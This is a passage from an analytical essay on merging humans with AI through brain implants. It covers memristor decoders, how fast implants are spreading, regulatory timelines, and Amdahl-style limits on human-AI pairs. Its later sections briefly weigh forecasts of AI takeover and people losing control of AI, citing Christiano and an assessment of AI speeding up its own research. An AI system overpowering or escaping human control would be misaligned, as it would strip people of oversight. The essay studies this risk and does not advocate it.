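where R_on is the resistance when the whole film conducts well and R_off is the resistance when none of it does. With values of 1,000 and 100,000 ohms, for example, a film that is half converted has a resistance of 50,500 ohms. In the simplest model x grows in proportion to the charge that has passed, so M depends only on q, as Chua required.

Vongehr and Meng (2015), in *The Missing Memristor has Not been Found*, deny that this was Chua's component. Chua had predicted it from the symmetry between electricity and magnetism, but the film works without any magnetism. The "flux" in the 2008 account is just voltage added up over time. They also note that researchers had known about such films since the 1960s. But Chua accepted the discovery, and later argued that all memories based on switching a resistance are memristors.

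Kim, Pershin and colleagues (2019) tested that broader claim in *An experimental proof that resistance-switching memory cells are not memristors*. They connected a capacitor in series with each device, so that the same charge passed through both. Once the capacitor had emptied, the net charge through the device was zero, and an ideal memristor would have returned to its original resistance. One copper-based device started at 53,000 ohms. A pulse of 0.4 volts left its resistance unchanged, but after a pulse of 1 volt it stayed at 19,500 ohms. Commercial devices also failed, in a series of more than 60 tests.

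The dispute continues, and *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing*, a review from August 2026, still credits Hewlett-Packard with validating Chua's prediction. The critics have the better argument about the physics, but it hardly affects brain interfaces, because engineers now use "memristor" for almost any component with an adjustable resistance that lasts without power. The failure that Kim and colleagues found is even useful, since their device switched only above about 0.7 volts and a circuit could therefore read it at a lower voltage without disturbing it. Reading an ideal memristor would shift its resistance slightly each time unless an equal current then flowed back.

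Many of today's memristors store their value in a filament, a thin conducting thread through a layer of insulator. A voltage pulse lines up metal atoms, or gaps left by missing oxygen atoms, until they bridge the layer and the resistance drops. A pulse in the opposite direction breaks the bridge. Weaker pulses can thicken or thin the filament, or leave it only partway across the layer, which gives resistances between the two extremes.

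### Multiplying with a grid

The main use of memristors in computing is to multiply a list of numbers by a table of numbers, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Engineers lay rows of parallel wires across a second set of parallel wires and put a memristor at each crossing. Each memristor stores one number from the table as its conductance, which is one divided by its resistance. Engineers apply the numbers in the list as voltages on the rows.

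By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is its conductance times the voltage on its row. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column add up. The total current from column j is therefore

I_j = Σ over i of G_ij × v_i

A grid might have two rows and two columns, with 0.2 volts applied to the first row and 0.1 volts to the second. Conductances are in microsiemens (µS), and one microsiemens passes one microamp (µA) per volt.

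| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 50 µS passes 10 µA | 10 µS passes 2 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 20 µS passes 2 µA | 40 µS passes 4 µA |
| Total current | 12 µA | 6 µA |

The grid has done four multiplications and two additions in the time the currents take to settle. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 would do a million multiplications in a single step. An ordinary computer stores the table in memory and has to carry each number to the processor and back. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, describe this traffic as a growing limit on speed and energy efficiency.

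A conductance can't be negative, but many neural network weights are. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to use two memristors for each weight and subtract one column's current from the other's. A weight of −30 could then be a conductance of 10 minus a conductance of 40. Current also leaks along unintended routes through neighbouring memristors, so designers often add a transistor at each crossing to block it, which makes the grid larger.

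A simple cursor decoder uses the same arithmetic, v = Wr + b. The firing rates r go in as voltages, the conductances hold the weights W, and adding the fixed offset b to the column currents gives the cursor's velocity v. A decoder with 96 electrodes and two directions of movement would need 192 weights, or 384 memristors at two per weight.

### How far the likeness to a synapse goes

The strength of a synapse determines how much a spike in one neuron affects the next, as a memristor's conductance determines how much current a voltage drives through it. A neuron adds up the effects of its inputs, as a column of memristors adds up currents. Synapses and memristors both store a value that scales the signals passing through them, and past activity can change that value. Fairfield compares filaments to synaptic connections because repeated pulses can strengthen or weaken them.

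Memristors resemble synapses much less in the details. Most synapses pass signals chemically and in only one direction, whereas a resistor conducts both ways. Synapses often fail to transmit a spike, and their effect depends on the timing of recent spikes and on chemicals such as dopamine. A synapse also changes in response to activity in the neurons it connects, while a typical memristor grid keeps its values until a control circuit rewrites them.

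Some softer devices come closer by responding to chemical signals that metal electrodes usually miss. Knowable Magazine's *Making computer chips act more like brain cells* describes a polymer device in which dopamine released by living cells changes the electrical state of an artificial neuron. Stanford describes a similar artificial synapse that keeps part of the change after the cells have released their chemicals. These devices register how much of a chemical has accumulated, but not what the cells were communicating.

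### A decoder made of memristors

The most practical use so far is decoding. In February 2025, researchers from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), Tsinghua University and Tianjin University described in *Nature Electronics* a decoder that ran on a chip with about 128,000 memristors. They built it for non-invasive interfaces, according to HKU's *Neuromorphic Memristor Chips Revolutionize Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025).

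The researchers used it to fly a drone that could move in four independent ways. Laoyaoba, a Chinese site covering the chip industry, reports that the decoder worked with visually evoked signals, the brain's responses to what a person is looking at. Such systems typically show several lights flickering at different rates. The visual cortex responds at the rate of whichever light the user is watching, which reveals the chosen command. Conventional software processes these signals in several stages. The researchers merged three of those stages into one pass through the grid, which cut the computation by a factor of 6.5.

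The decoder identified 85.17 per cent of commands correctly, about as many as software did, according to HKU (2025). It used 1,643 times less energy than a system built on a general-purpose processor, and its normalised speed was 216 times higher. These gains are large, but a custom digital chip would also outperform a general-purpose processor at one fixed task. The comparison also covers only the decoding. If decoding took a fifth of an interface's power, and amplifiers and radio took the rest, even a decoder that used no power would cut the total by only 20 per cent.

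About one command in seven was still wrong, and the user chose commands by looking at options in a short menu. An eye tracker could probably have detected the same choices. The experiment shows that memristors can run a decoder using little energy, but not that they can extract more information from a brain.

The team also let the decoder adapt. When people notice a machine making a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response. The researchers used this response as feedback while they collected new examples, and adjusted the conductances accordingly. Ten participants used the system for about six hours each, and accuracy was around 20 per cent higher than without the updates. According to Laoyaoba, most of the early improvement came from changes in the decoder, and the participants' brains contributed more over time.

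This mutual adjustment is the closest the memristor literature comes to a brain and a machine that learn to work together. But it doesn't require memristors, since the speech decoder at Davis also retrains itself during use and runs on ordinary computers. Memristors may make such updates efficient enough to run on a small chip.

That could matter for implants, which have to stay within a degree or so of body temperature. Sending data out through the skull takes power, so it helps to process the data first and send less of it. An implant that samples 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits a sample, produces about 205 million bits a second. If each electrode detects ten spikes a second and the implant transmits only a 10-bit label for each spike, the total falls to about 100,000 bits a second.

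Chips that do this can use very little power. *1024-Channel 0.8V 23.9-nW/Channel Event-based Compute In-memory Neural Spike Detector* (2025) describes one that, at the rate in its title, would use about 25 millionths of a watt in total. In *Architectural Exploration of Hybrid Neural Decoders for Neuromorphic Implantable BMI*, Mohan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) filtered the incoming signals so that 192 to 554 times fewer events reached the decoder. Their decoder, a network of artificial neurons that communicate in spikes, needed 5 to 23 times less computation and memory than two more conventional networks. This reduction comes from the network's design and doesn't require memristors.

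Computing power doesn't limit how fast today's users can communicate, either. The spike-detector paper cites a speech-decoding processor, presented in 2025, that handles 200 words a minute on 3.9 milliwatts, while the fastest speech-implant users have reached fewer than 80. The case for cooler chips is stronger for future implants with many thousands of electrodes, where a small amount of heat from each would add up.

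### Connecting memristors to living neurons

A more ambitious idea is to use memristors as synapses between living and artificial neurons. *Memristive synapses connect brain and silicon spiking neurons* (Serb, Corna and colleagues, 2020) describes a chain of three neurons connected this way. An artificial neuron on a chip in Zurich sent spikes to a rat neuron in a dish in Padua, which sent spikes to a second artificial neuron in Zurich. The memristors that set the strength of the two links were in Southampton, and the three laboratories communicated over the internet.

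At first the artificial neuron fired ten times a second, but its link to the rat neuron was too weak to make the rat neuron fire. The researchers raised the rate to 25 times a second for 20 seconds, which strengthened the link, and the rat neuron began to fire. It kept firing when they returned the rate to ten. When they lowered the rate to four, the link weakened and the rat neuron stopped firing. Real synapses in the hippocampus behave similarly, strengthening under fast stimulation and weakening under slow stimulation.

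The memristors had a smaller part in this than the title suggests. Software calculated how each link should change, and an instrument then set the memristor's resistance to match. A stronger link corresponded to a higher resistance, which would have weakened the signal if the current had flowed through the memristor to the cell. Instead, the control system read the resistance as a stored number and converted it into a stimulus. An ordinary memory chip could have held the same number, although the experiment did show that a memristor could hold it and that the loop worked.

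The setup would also be hard to scale up. To record from the rat neuron, the researchers attached a glass pipette to that one cell, a delicate procedure suited to a laboratory dish. They said less invasive electrodes could replace the pipette. The internet links caused delays of 10 to 90 milliseconds, so the learning rule had to depend on average firing rates, whereas many real synapses respond to timing differences of a few milliseconds.

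Juzekaeva and colleagues used a circuit containing one organic memristive device to link two unconnected neurons in a slice of rat brain, according to *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications*, a January 2026 review. At first, spikes from the first cell had too little effect to make the second one fire. As the researchers kept stimulating the first cell, the device's resistance gradually fell, and once it had dropped to about half its original value, the second cell fired reliably. The device strengthened the link without software controlling when it did so. However, according to *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, a 2025 review, such devices still fail to reproduce key behaviours of synapses.

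*Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* (Northwestern University, April 2026) describes artificial neurons that engineers printed from inks containing graphene and molybdenum disulphide. Current through each device forms a narrow conducting filament, which produces single spikes, steady firing or bursts. Earlier artificial neurons fired too slowly or too fast, but the spikes from these devices matched natural ones closely enough in duration and shape to activate neurons in slices of mouse cerebellum.

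Both natural-looking spikes and the ordinary pulses that implants already use can make a cell fire. Natural-looking spikes would help most if they let engineers stimulate cells more gently or selectively, but the slice experiments did not test that in a working brain. The shape of a spike also does not determine what information it should convey to the cells that receive it. Memristor circuits still have to reach the tissue through electrodes, chemicals or some other contact, so they share the problem of current spreading to neighbouring cells.

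### Replacing brain tissue

Using memristor circuits to take over the function of brain tissue, whether damaged or healthy, would be a much bigger step than connecting circuits to it. Even if engineers could build the parts, that would not settle whether a person would survive the gradual replacement of their neurons.

Engineers would first have to know what each part must do. For a single neuron, this includes which cells connect to it, how strongly, and whether each connection makes it more or less likely to fire. Signals on the same branch can also strengthen or block one another, so a neuron does more than add up its inputs. The engineers would also need to know how the connections change with learning and how the surrounding chemistry alters the cell's behaviour. Then they would need to measure all this in a particular living person, because a generic hippocampus would not contain that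 person's memories.

The nearest thing to such a survey used dead tissue. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, made from electron-microscope images of thousands of thin slices. The sample contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Copying it with one memristor per synapse would take nearly 1,200 chips the size of the one that flew the drone. The map shows where the cells connect, but the strength of each connection in the living brain can only be estimated from how the synapse looks in the images.

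*Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* (2025) describes single artificial neurons, made from memristors, that could be adjusted to fire like neurons in the sensory, premotor or motor areas of a monkey's brain. But the paper calls hardware emulation of a whole brain unlikely in the near future. Matching the pattern of a neuron's spikes is also easier than responding correctly to every input the neuron might receive.

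Engineers might be able to copy what a brain region does without copying every synapse. The memory prosthesis tested on epilepsy patients does this for one part of the hippocampus. It produced mixed results using computer models that ran on conventional hardware. The models' inaccuracy limited those results, and running the same models on memristors would not have corrected their mistakes. Fairfield raises this problem for the whole field when she asks what we would gain from brain-like devices without a way to work out how neurons encode information.

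### Variation, drift and wear

No two memristors are quite alike, because small differences in how atoms settle change the resistance. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) reports that devices made from molybdenum disulphide varied by 19.7 per cent when switched one way and 18.5 per cent when switched back. If the conductance of the 50-microsiemens device in the example above were 20 per cent too high, the first column would give 14 microamps instead of 12.

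Random errors partly cancel in a large grid. With 100 similar devices in a column, independent errors of 20 per cent in each would cause an error of only about 2 per cent in the total. Subtracting one column's total from another's can undo this benefit. If the positive column gives 1,000 microamps and the negative one 980, the difference is 20 microamps, but independent errors of 2 per cent in each total would typically make it wrong by about 28.

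The same device also varies from one use to the next. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) puts the usual precision of analog memories below six bits, or 64 levels. Designers therefore often add a digital processor to correct the results, which uses some of the energy the grid saved. The paper is about a molecular device with 14 bits, or 16,384 levels. If manufacturers could produce such devices in large numbers, precision would be much less of a problem. For now, engineers can reduce the variation by setting each device with a series of pulses, according to *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026).

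Stored values also drift. According to the same study, filament devices hold their low-resistance state better than their high-resistance state, so a grid's errors would not be uniform. Some light-sensitive memristors in the vision-sensor review kept their state for just over 7,000 seconds, or about two hours. That may be enough for a sensor that combines recent images, but a decoder whose stored values faded this quickly would need constant correction.

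Writing to a memristor gradually wears it out. Most devices in the vision-sensor review last between a million and a billion writes. A decoder that rewrote each weight once a minute would reach a million writes in about two years, and the best devices would last longer than the patient's lifetime. An artificial synapse that changed with every spike, at ten spikes a second, would reach a million writes in 28 hours and a billion in just over three years. Memristors are therefore far better suited to decoders, whose weights change slowly, than to artificial synapses that keep changing throughout a person's life.

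Another problem is that the grid needs converters at its edges, to turn digital data into voltages on the way in and currents into digital numbers on the way out. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) describes these converters, which use energy and space and round off the values. In the simplest design, a grid with N rows and N columns needs 2N converters for N² multiplications, so larger grids make better use of them. But larger grids also have longer wires, whose resistance distorts the result. *MemIntelli* (2025), a program for simulating such chips, has to model the wires, the converters and random variation together, because the real current can differ noticeably from the simple sum.

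Variation between memristors is also a problem for speech recognition, an obvious use for an implant's decoder. *Running Conventional Automatic Speech Recognition on Memristor Hardware* (2025) warns that this variation can make the multiplication inaccurate, and says engineers must study its effects before they can rely on the hardware.

### Large neuromorphic systems

Neuromorphic hardware is modelled on neurons and synapses, but most large systems use ordinary transistors rather than memristors. IBM's TrueNorth chip, released in 2014, simulated a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Fairfield reports that TrueNorth used one ten-thousandth of the energy of a comparable conventional chip. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, which combines 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts.

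A human brain has about 75 times as many neurons as Hala Point. Seventy-five of these systems would roughly match the brain's neuron count, but they would draw up to 195,000 watts, compared with about 20 for the brain. Their neurons would also be much simpler than real ones, and they would not reproduce the connections in any particular person's brain. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of how close these machines are to replacing brain tissue.

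The vision-sensor review lists smaller products, Loihi 2 and SynSense's Speck, as already on sale. It places memristor computing at level 6 or 7 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, meaning that prototypes work in realistic conditions. Memristor-based vision sensors are only at levels 2 to 5.

### Cheaper computing for implants and for AI

Memristors could support the third premise of the argument for merging, that engineers can build a high-bandwidth link, because a chip that produces less heat can handle more electrodes. They do much less to support the fifth, that the joined system keeps pace with AI working alone. Advocates sometimes treat brain-like hardware as a way for people to keep up with AI, but AI developers can buy the same chips.

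The amount of computing a system can do each second is its efficiency multiplied by the power it uses. Suppose an implant can safely use 0.02 watts, while a data centre uses 100 million watts. With equally efficient chips, the data centre does five billion times as much computing as the implant. If memristors made both 1,643 times more efficient, that ratio would not change.

AI is one of the main reasons for developing this hardware. Ulmann and colleagues link the renewed interest in analog computing to the energy demands of AI data centres. Mark Hersam, who led the Northwestern study, gives the same reason for developing his printed neurons, although they can also activate living cells. Knowable Magazine reports that some companies already use memristors and related devices to speed up AI programs.

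An advocate could reply that the ratio is the wrong measure. A data centre can draw more power when it needs more computing, but an implant that did so would overheat the brain. An efficiency gain that only lowers costs for an AI company might therefore make an implant possible. Small decoders may also tolerate imprecise memristors better than large AI models do, so implants could benefit first. And an implant would not have to match a data centre if it could connect to one.

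This reply is right about what implants need, but it relies on memristors to improve the connection. Suppose a chip 1,643 times more efficient allowed an implant to handle 1,643 times as many electrodes. That is nearly 11 doublings, but in the earlier illustration an array of 96 electrodes needed about 14 to match a computer mouse. Even this increase would require surgeons to fit more than 150,000 electrodes into the brain.

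## Whether implants could reach enough people in time

In late 2026, probably fewer than 200 people worldwide had a long-term BCI implant. About 120 of them were in China, according to Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory, who is cited in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (脑机新声, 2026). He counted only people who had had a device for more than a month and still had it. Synchron's total was ten, according to the same article. Neuralink had passed 30, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. University programmes such as BrainGate account for most of the rest.

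The number of people with brain implants is growing quickly from a low base. China's Beinao-1, whose electrodes lie on the tough membrane around the brain, had nearly 30 users in June, according to Xinhua's *Brain to regain* (2026). People's Daily Online's *「北脳1号」、人体への埋め込み手術40例以上を実施 麻痺患者の運動機能再建を支援* (2026) reported more than 40 by November. At that rate the total doubles in about a year. Neuralink went from one participant to 30 in 34 months, doubling every seven months on average. But it already had 21 by January 2026, so its recent growth is closer to a doubling every 19 months.

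### From a first trial to approval

An American company that wants to sell an implant starts with a feasibility study, in which a few people try the device and the engineers fix what goes wrong. A pivotal trial then tests whether the device is safe and effective enough for its intended users. If it is, the company can apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for premarket approval, which lets it sell the device for the approved use.

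No implanted BCI has completed these steps in the United States. In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, which the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman notes that Neuralink did not give the trial's size or length. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives a 24-month follow-up period. If that is right, and surgeons operate throughout 2027, the last participants will finish at the end of 2029. Neuralink might be able to apply sooner with one-year results, but the FDA would still need months to review them.

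Synchron's experience shows how a schedule can slip. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company was preparing to start a pivotal trial that year, using part of a $200 million investment. Synchron expects its device to spread faster than its rivals' because doctors insert it through a vein, with techniques they already use for stents. But in November it paused enrollment in a trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes to the electronics in the body. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reported that the company had found no safety hazard and that the FDA had not ordered the pause. Synchron also cut staff and began expanding its engineering team to work on new hardware.

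China has moved faster. On 13 March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, a device made by Neuracle that reads neural signals from outside the brain's protective membrane and helps people with spinal injuries to grasp. Surgeons implanted the first commercial one on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026). By mid-November doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it. More than 20 Chinese hospitals have opened BCI clinics or wards, 脑机新声 reports, and a Shanghai insurance scheme covers NEO. Beinao-1's developers have finished enrolling participants in its registration trial and plan to apply for approval in 2027.

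China's government plans to start using its flagship BCI in leading hospitals nationwide by 2027 and to have clinical guidelines and technical standards by 2030, according to China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026). This could multiply the number of users within a few years. But the programme is meant to restore lost functions, and devices outside the brain's membrane record much coarser signals than a merger would need.

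### Operating on healthy people

Regulators weigh a device's benefits against its risks for a particular group of users. Someone who can't speak or move may gain enough from a device that types for them to reasonably accept brain surgery. A healthy person can already type, so the same operation offers them far less, and they have more to lose if a haemorrhage or infection damages their speech, movement or memory.

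Small trials cannot rule out rare disasters. If n people have an operation and none suffers a particular complication, statisticians can find the highest risk p that is still reasonably compatible with that result by solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. Even if all 200 current users had avoided a disabling stroke, for example, the true risk could be as high as 1.5 per cent. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 operations without a single case. At one in 1,000, operating on a million healthy people would still disable about 1,000 of them.

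Tu adds that when an implant works, people may come to depend on the function it provides and then lose it when the device fails. There is also little evidence about what happens when surgeons remove implants. Both problems would matter more to someone whose work or reasoning relied on the device.

The FDA approves some devices for healthy people, including breast implants and lasers for correcting eyesight. American doctors may also use an approved device for purposes the agency has not reviewed, so a surgeon could in principle give a healthy volunteer an implant once Neuralink has one on the market. The volunteer would get a device for controlling a computer, which they can already do well by hand. To approve an implant for enhancement, the FDA would require a trial showing that healthy people thought better with it, and no company has proposed such a trial or said how it would measure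 success.

Neuralink's current and planned trials are all for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or vision loss, according to Neuralink's *Clinical Trials*. The registration of its speech trial, copied on the website Syfrah, excludes healthy volunteers. Neuralink's elective implant for healthy people is still only planned, so nobody yet has a Neuralink implant for the purpose of merging with computers.

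### Growth in recording capacity

The devices must also improve. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011) examined 56 studies from the previous five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Going from 1,000 neurons to a million takes about ten doublings, or about 74 years at that pace.

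Human implants have improved slightly faster. BrainGate's first participant received 100 electrodes in 2004 and Neuralink's first received 1,024 in 2024, an average of one doubling every six years. At that rate, reaching a million electrodes would take another 60 years. But two devices are weak evidence of a trend, and Neuralink is spending far more than the university laboratories did. In 2025, Neuralink set a target of more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, which would require doubling the number roughly every year.

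Optical methods have advanced much faster in animals. In 2021, researchers at Rockefeller University recorded about a million neurons in a mouse by filming fluorescent proteins that brighten when cells are active. The method needs genetic modification and a window in the skull, and it tracks activity too slowly to time individual spikes. Still, it shows that the old trend need not continue, and that someone may find a way to do without electrodes altogether.

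### How soon AI could overtake people

AI is improving on a much shorter timescale. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. The estimate covers one company, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on tasks with vague goals, such as running a government.

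Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI systems on human feedback, went further the same month. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He did not predict a date, but if most of the danger comes before November 2029, Neuralink may not even have permission by then to sell its first product to people with ALS.

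Other forecasters have expected much slower progress. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites a 2014 survey in which the typical expert gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040. Respondents gave superintelligence only a 10 per cent chance of following within two years, and a 75 per cent chance within 30. In a larger 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the same group's survey a year earlier, that date was 2060.

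These surveys are old for the field, and a 13-year shift between two consecutive ones suggests that respondents had underestimated the pace of progress. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more durable argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations and laws take time to adapt even after a capability exists. That could leave people in charge for longer than Christiano fears. The same obstacles would slow the spread of implants, since hospitals and laws would have to adapt to them too.

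### Counting the doublings

Take 200 people as a generous starting point and one million as the target. The number of doublings required is

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 200) = log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3

If the number of users doubles every year, it will pass a million in early 2039. The date depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Time to double | Where the rate comes from | Users reach one million |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Neuralink's average since its first implant | 2034 |
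| 12 months | Beinao-1, June to November 2026 | 2039 |
| 19 months | Neuralink, January to November 2026 | 2046 |

If the number of users doubled every year, it would reach only 1,600 in the three years Christiano had in mind. It would reach about 200,000 in ten years, after which Musk thinks people are unlikely to be in charge. To reach a million in three years, the number would have to double every three months, and surgeons would have to perform about half of all the operations in the final three months.

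Cochlear implants, the most successful devices of this general kind, suggest how quickly brain implants could spread. The FDA approved the first one in 1984, and the world total did not reach a million until around 2022. That took nearly four decades even though the implants restore hearing, insurers often pay for them, and the surgery stays outside the brain. Demand for a device that made people much smarter might be far greater, if such a device could be made to work.

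If the slower forecasts are right, a million people could have implants before machines surpass humans. But many of today's devices can do little more than move a cursor or a glove. Unless users replaced them with devices that could merge a brain with a computer, the count toward a million would have to start again from the first such device.

### How many people would be enough

A million people would be about one in 8,000. In Musk's version of the argument, billions of people merged with computers decide the future together. Reaching all eight billion would take about 25 doublings, and at one doubling a year, that would take until 2052. His plan therefore needs either AI to develop very slowly or a device that requires no surgery and can spread as smartphones did. An ultrasound headset might eventually spread that way, but current ones are a long way from reading or writing thoughts.

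Giving implants to a much smaller group might be enough to keep people in control. If implants helped heads of government, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies understand what advanced systems were doing, these leaders could make better decisions for everyone else. Covering them would take only a few thousand implants, which is feasible, but it would give up the wide distribution that was Musk's safeguard against a small group dominating the rest. These leaders would also be among the worst candidates for experimental surgery, since a complication could disable a president and a foreign intelligence service could hack the implant.

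The most modest proposal is to give implants to a few hundred alignment researchers. Surgeons have already given implants to almost that many patients, so the number of operations would hardly be an obstacle. McAleese lists cognitive enhancement among the factors that could reduce the danger from AI, and better researchers might solve problems that a larger number of ordinary researchers could not.

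No implant is known to make a healthy researcher better at research. If one raised the output of 300 researchers by 20 per cent, the gain would equal the work of 60 more researchers, whom a funder could hire without waiting for a trial. The surgery would be justified only if enhancement produced insights that hiring could not, which would take a far larger effect than any experiment has shown. Even if it did, the researchers would be using their implants to make separate AI systems safe, so nobody else would need to merge.

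### Using AI to speed up neurotechnology

Advocates can reply that past growth is a poor guide because AI will accelerate work on brain interfaces too. OpenAI gives this as a reason for backing Merge Labs, and says it will provide AI models and other tools to speed up the company's research. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* reports that OpenAI was the largest investor in the $252 million round and that Merge is still in an early research phase. AI could plausibly help design proteins, predict which materials cause scarring and decode noisy signals. It could also rule out bad designs before anyone tests them on people, which might save years.

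Human trials are harder to speed up than design and laboratory work. Suppose a device takes six years of design and laboratory work, then six years of human trials and review. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 6.6. Making it a hundred times faster saves only another six and a half months. Tissue heals at its own pace, users need time to learn, and researchers must either wait five years to find out whether an electrode lasts that long or trust a prediction. Synchron's American feasibility study had only six participants, but the company still had to wait for 12 months of follow-up after the last operation, as MedTech Dive reported. Neuralink's first trial measures safety at 12 months and continues for up to 72 months, according to its registration, which is also copied on Syfrah.

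Regulators can move faster in an emergency. In 2020 drug companies took less than a year to develop and test the first COVID-19 vaccines, partly by running stages in parallel. Those trials had tens of thousands of participants, and infections were common enough to show within months whether the vaccines worked. Someone who shared Christiano's fears might argue that nobody should worry about an electrode failing in 2032 if people could lose control in 2029. That is a fair reason to accept more risk and shorter trials, but accepting them wouldn't produce a device that works, and people who don't share the fear have little reason to volunteer.

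AI also helps AI research more directly than it helps neurotechnology. A laboratory can test a new training method in days and copy a successful model to all its data centres, whereas each new implant needs a patient and a surgeon. The acceleration METR measured is therefore more likely to widen the gap between the two fields than to close it. The reply succeeds only if there is a period when AI is good enough to invent the link but has not yet put human control at risk. People would also have to trust AI to design something for their own brains.

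### Slowing AI down

The alternative is to delay superhuman AI so that implants have more time. Musk's 2017 condition that AI should not get too far ahead of the interface implies such a delay. McAleese makes a general case for delay. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Waiting a year would add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk from natural disasters such as asteroids. It would also prolong the dangers from engineered diseases and other technologies, which a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent. By these rough estimates, delay can be worthwhile even if nobody ever gets an implant.

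If the number of people with implants doubled every year, reaching a million users would take about 12 years. AI companies and governments would have to hold back AI development for that long, or the implants would come too late. But they could also use that time to work on alignment, which might make merging unnecessary.

Merging could still help if a pause were possible but only temporary. Chips get cheaper and methods leak, so a ban that holds for one decade might fail in the next. People who had used the first decade to improve their own abilities would then be better prepared. But the pause would have to come first, so its supporters would have to win agreement to it without help from implants.

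## Whether a joined person could keep pace with AI alone

The fifth premise holds that if a reliable two-way link reached people in time, a person joined to a computer would keep pace with AI that has no human attached. But the person would still think at a biological speed. If every important decision has to pass through the person, the pair can't go much faster than the person can. The machine could keep its speed by going ahead without waiting, but it would then be doing the work alone.

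### How a small human share limits speed

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the remaining part comes to dominate. Let s be the share of the work that must go at the old speed, and suppose a machine does the rest k times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

A person working alone might need 100 hours for a project, including five hours of choices they want to keep making themselves. If a machine 100 times faster than the person takes over the other 95 hours of work, it finishes that part in 57 minutes. The whole project then takes just under six hours, which is 16.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave the five hours of choices, so the pair could never finish the project more than 20 times faster than the person alone.

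| Speed of the machine's part | Person does 5% of the work | Person does 5%, twice as fast | Person does 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 29.0 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 38.5 | 91.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 40 | 100 |

The third column shows what an excellent implant might do. If it let people make choices in half the time, the ceiling would rise from 20 to 40. Handing four-fifths of those choices to the machine instead would raise the ceiling to 100 without surgery. An AI working alone at 1,000 times human speed would still be ten times faster, so a company or an army whose rival used one would be under constant pressure to reduce the human share further.

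Running several projects at once lets the machine work on one while the person reviews another. But each project still needs five hours of the person's time, so the pair can finish at most 20 projects in 100 hours.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the human share of the work is fixed, but it may not be. In 1988 John Gustafson observed that people use faster computers to take on bigger jobs, and that the part that cannot be sped up need not grow with the job. If five hours of direction were enough for 95,000 hours' worth of machine work, the person would do only about 0.005 per cent of the total and would hardly slow it down. Each hour of human thought would direct 19,000 hours of work instead of 19. Whether the person would still be deciding anything depends on how much of the result those five hours determine.

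### The constant-factor argument

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer niplav, collects the arguments for and against using brain interfaces to make AI safe. The objection niplav found most persuasive is that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already correct an AI system, inspect its workings or rate its plans. An implant would let them do these things faster, multiplying their effectiveness by some constant. If it made people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage would be gone once the AI became twice as capable.

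How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly AI improves. If its capability doubles every d years, an implant that multiplies a person's effectiveness by c buys

d × log₂ c

years. With a doubling every year, a twofold gain lasts one year and a tenfold gain about three years and four months. To hold their position permanently, people would need links that kept improving as fast as AI does, and brains that could make use of the improvements.

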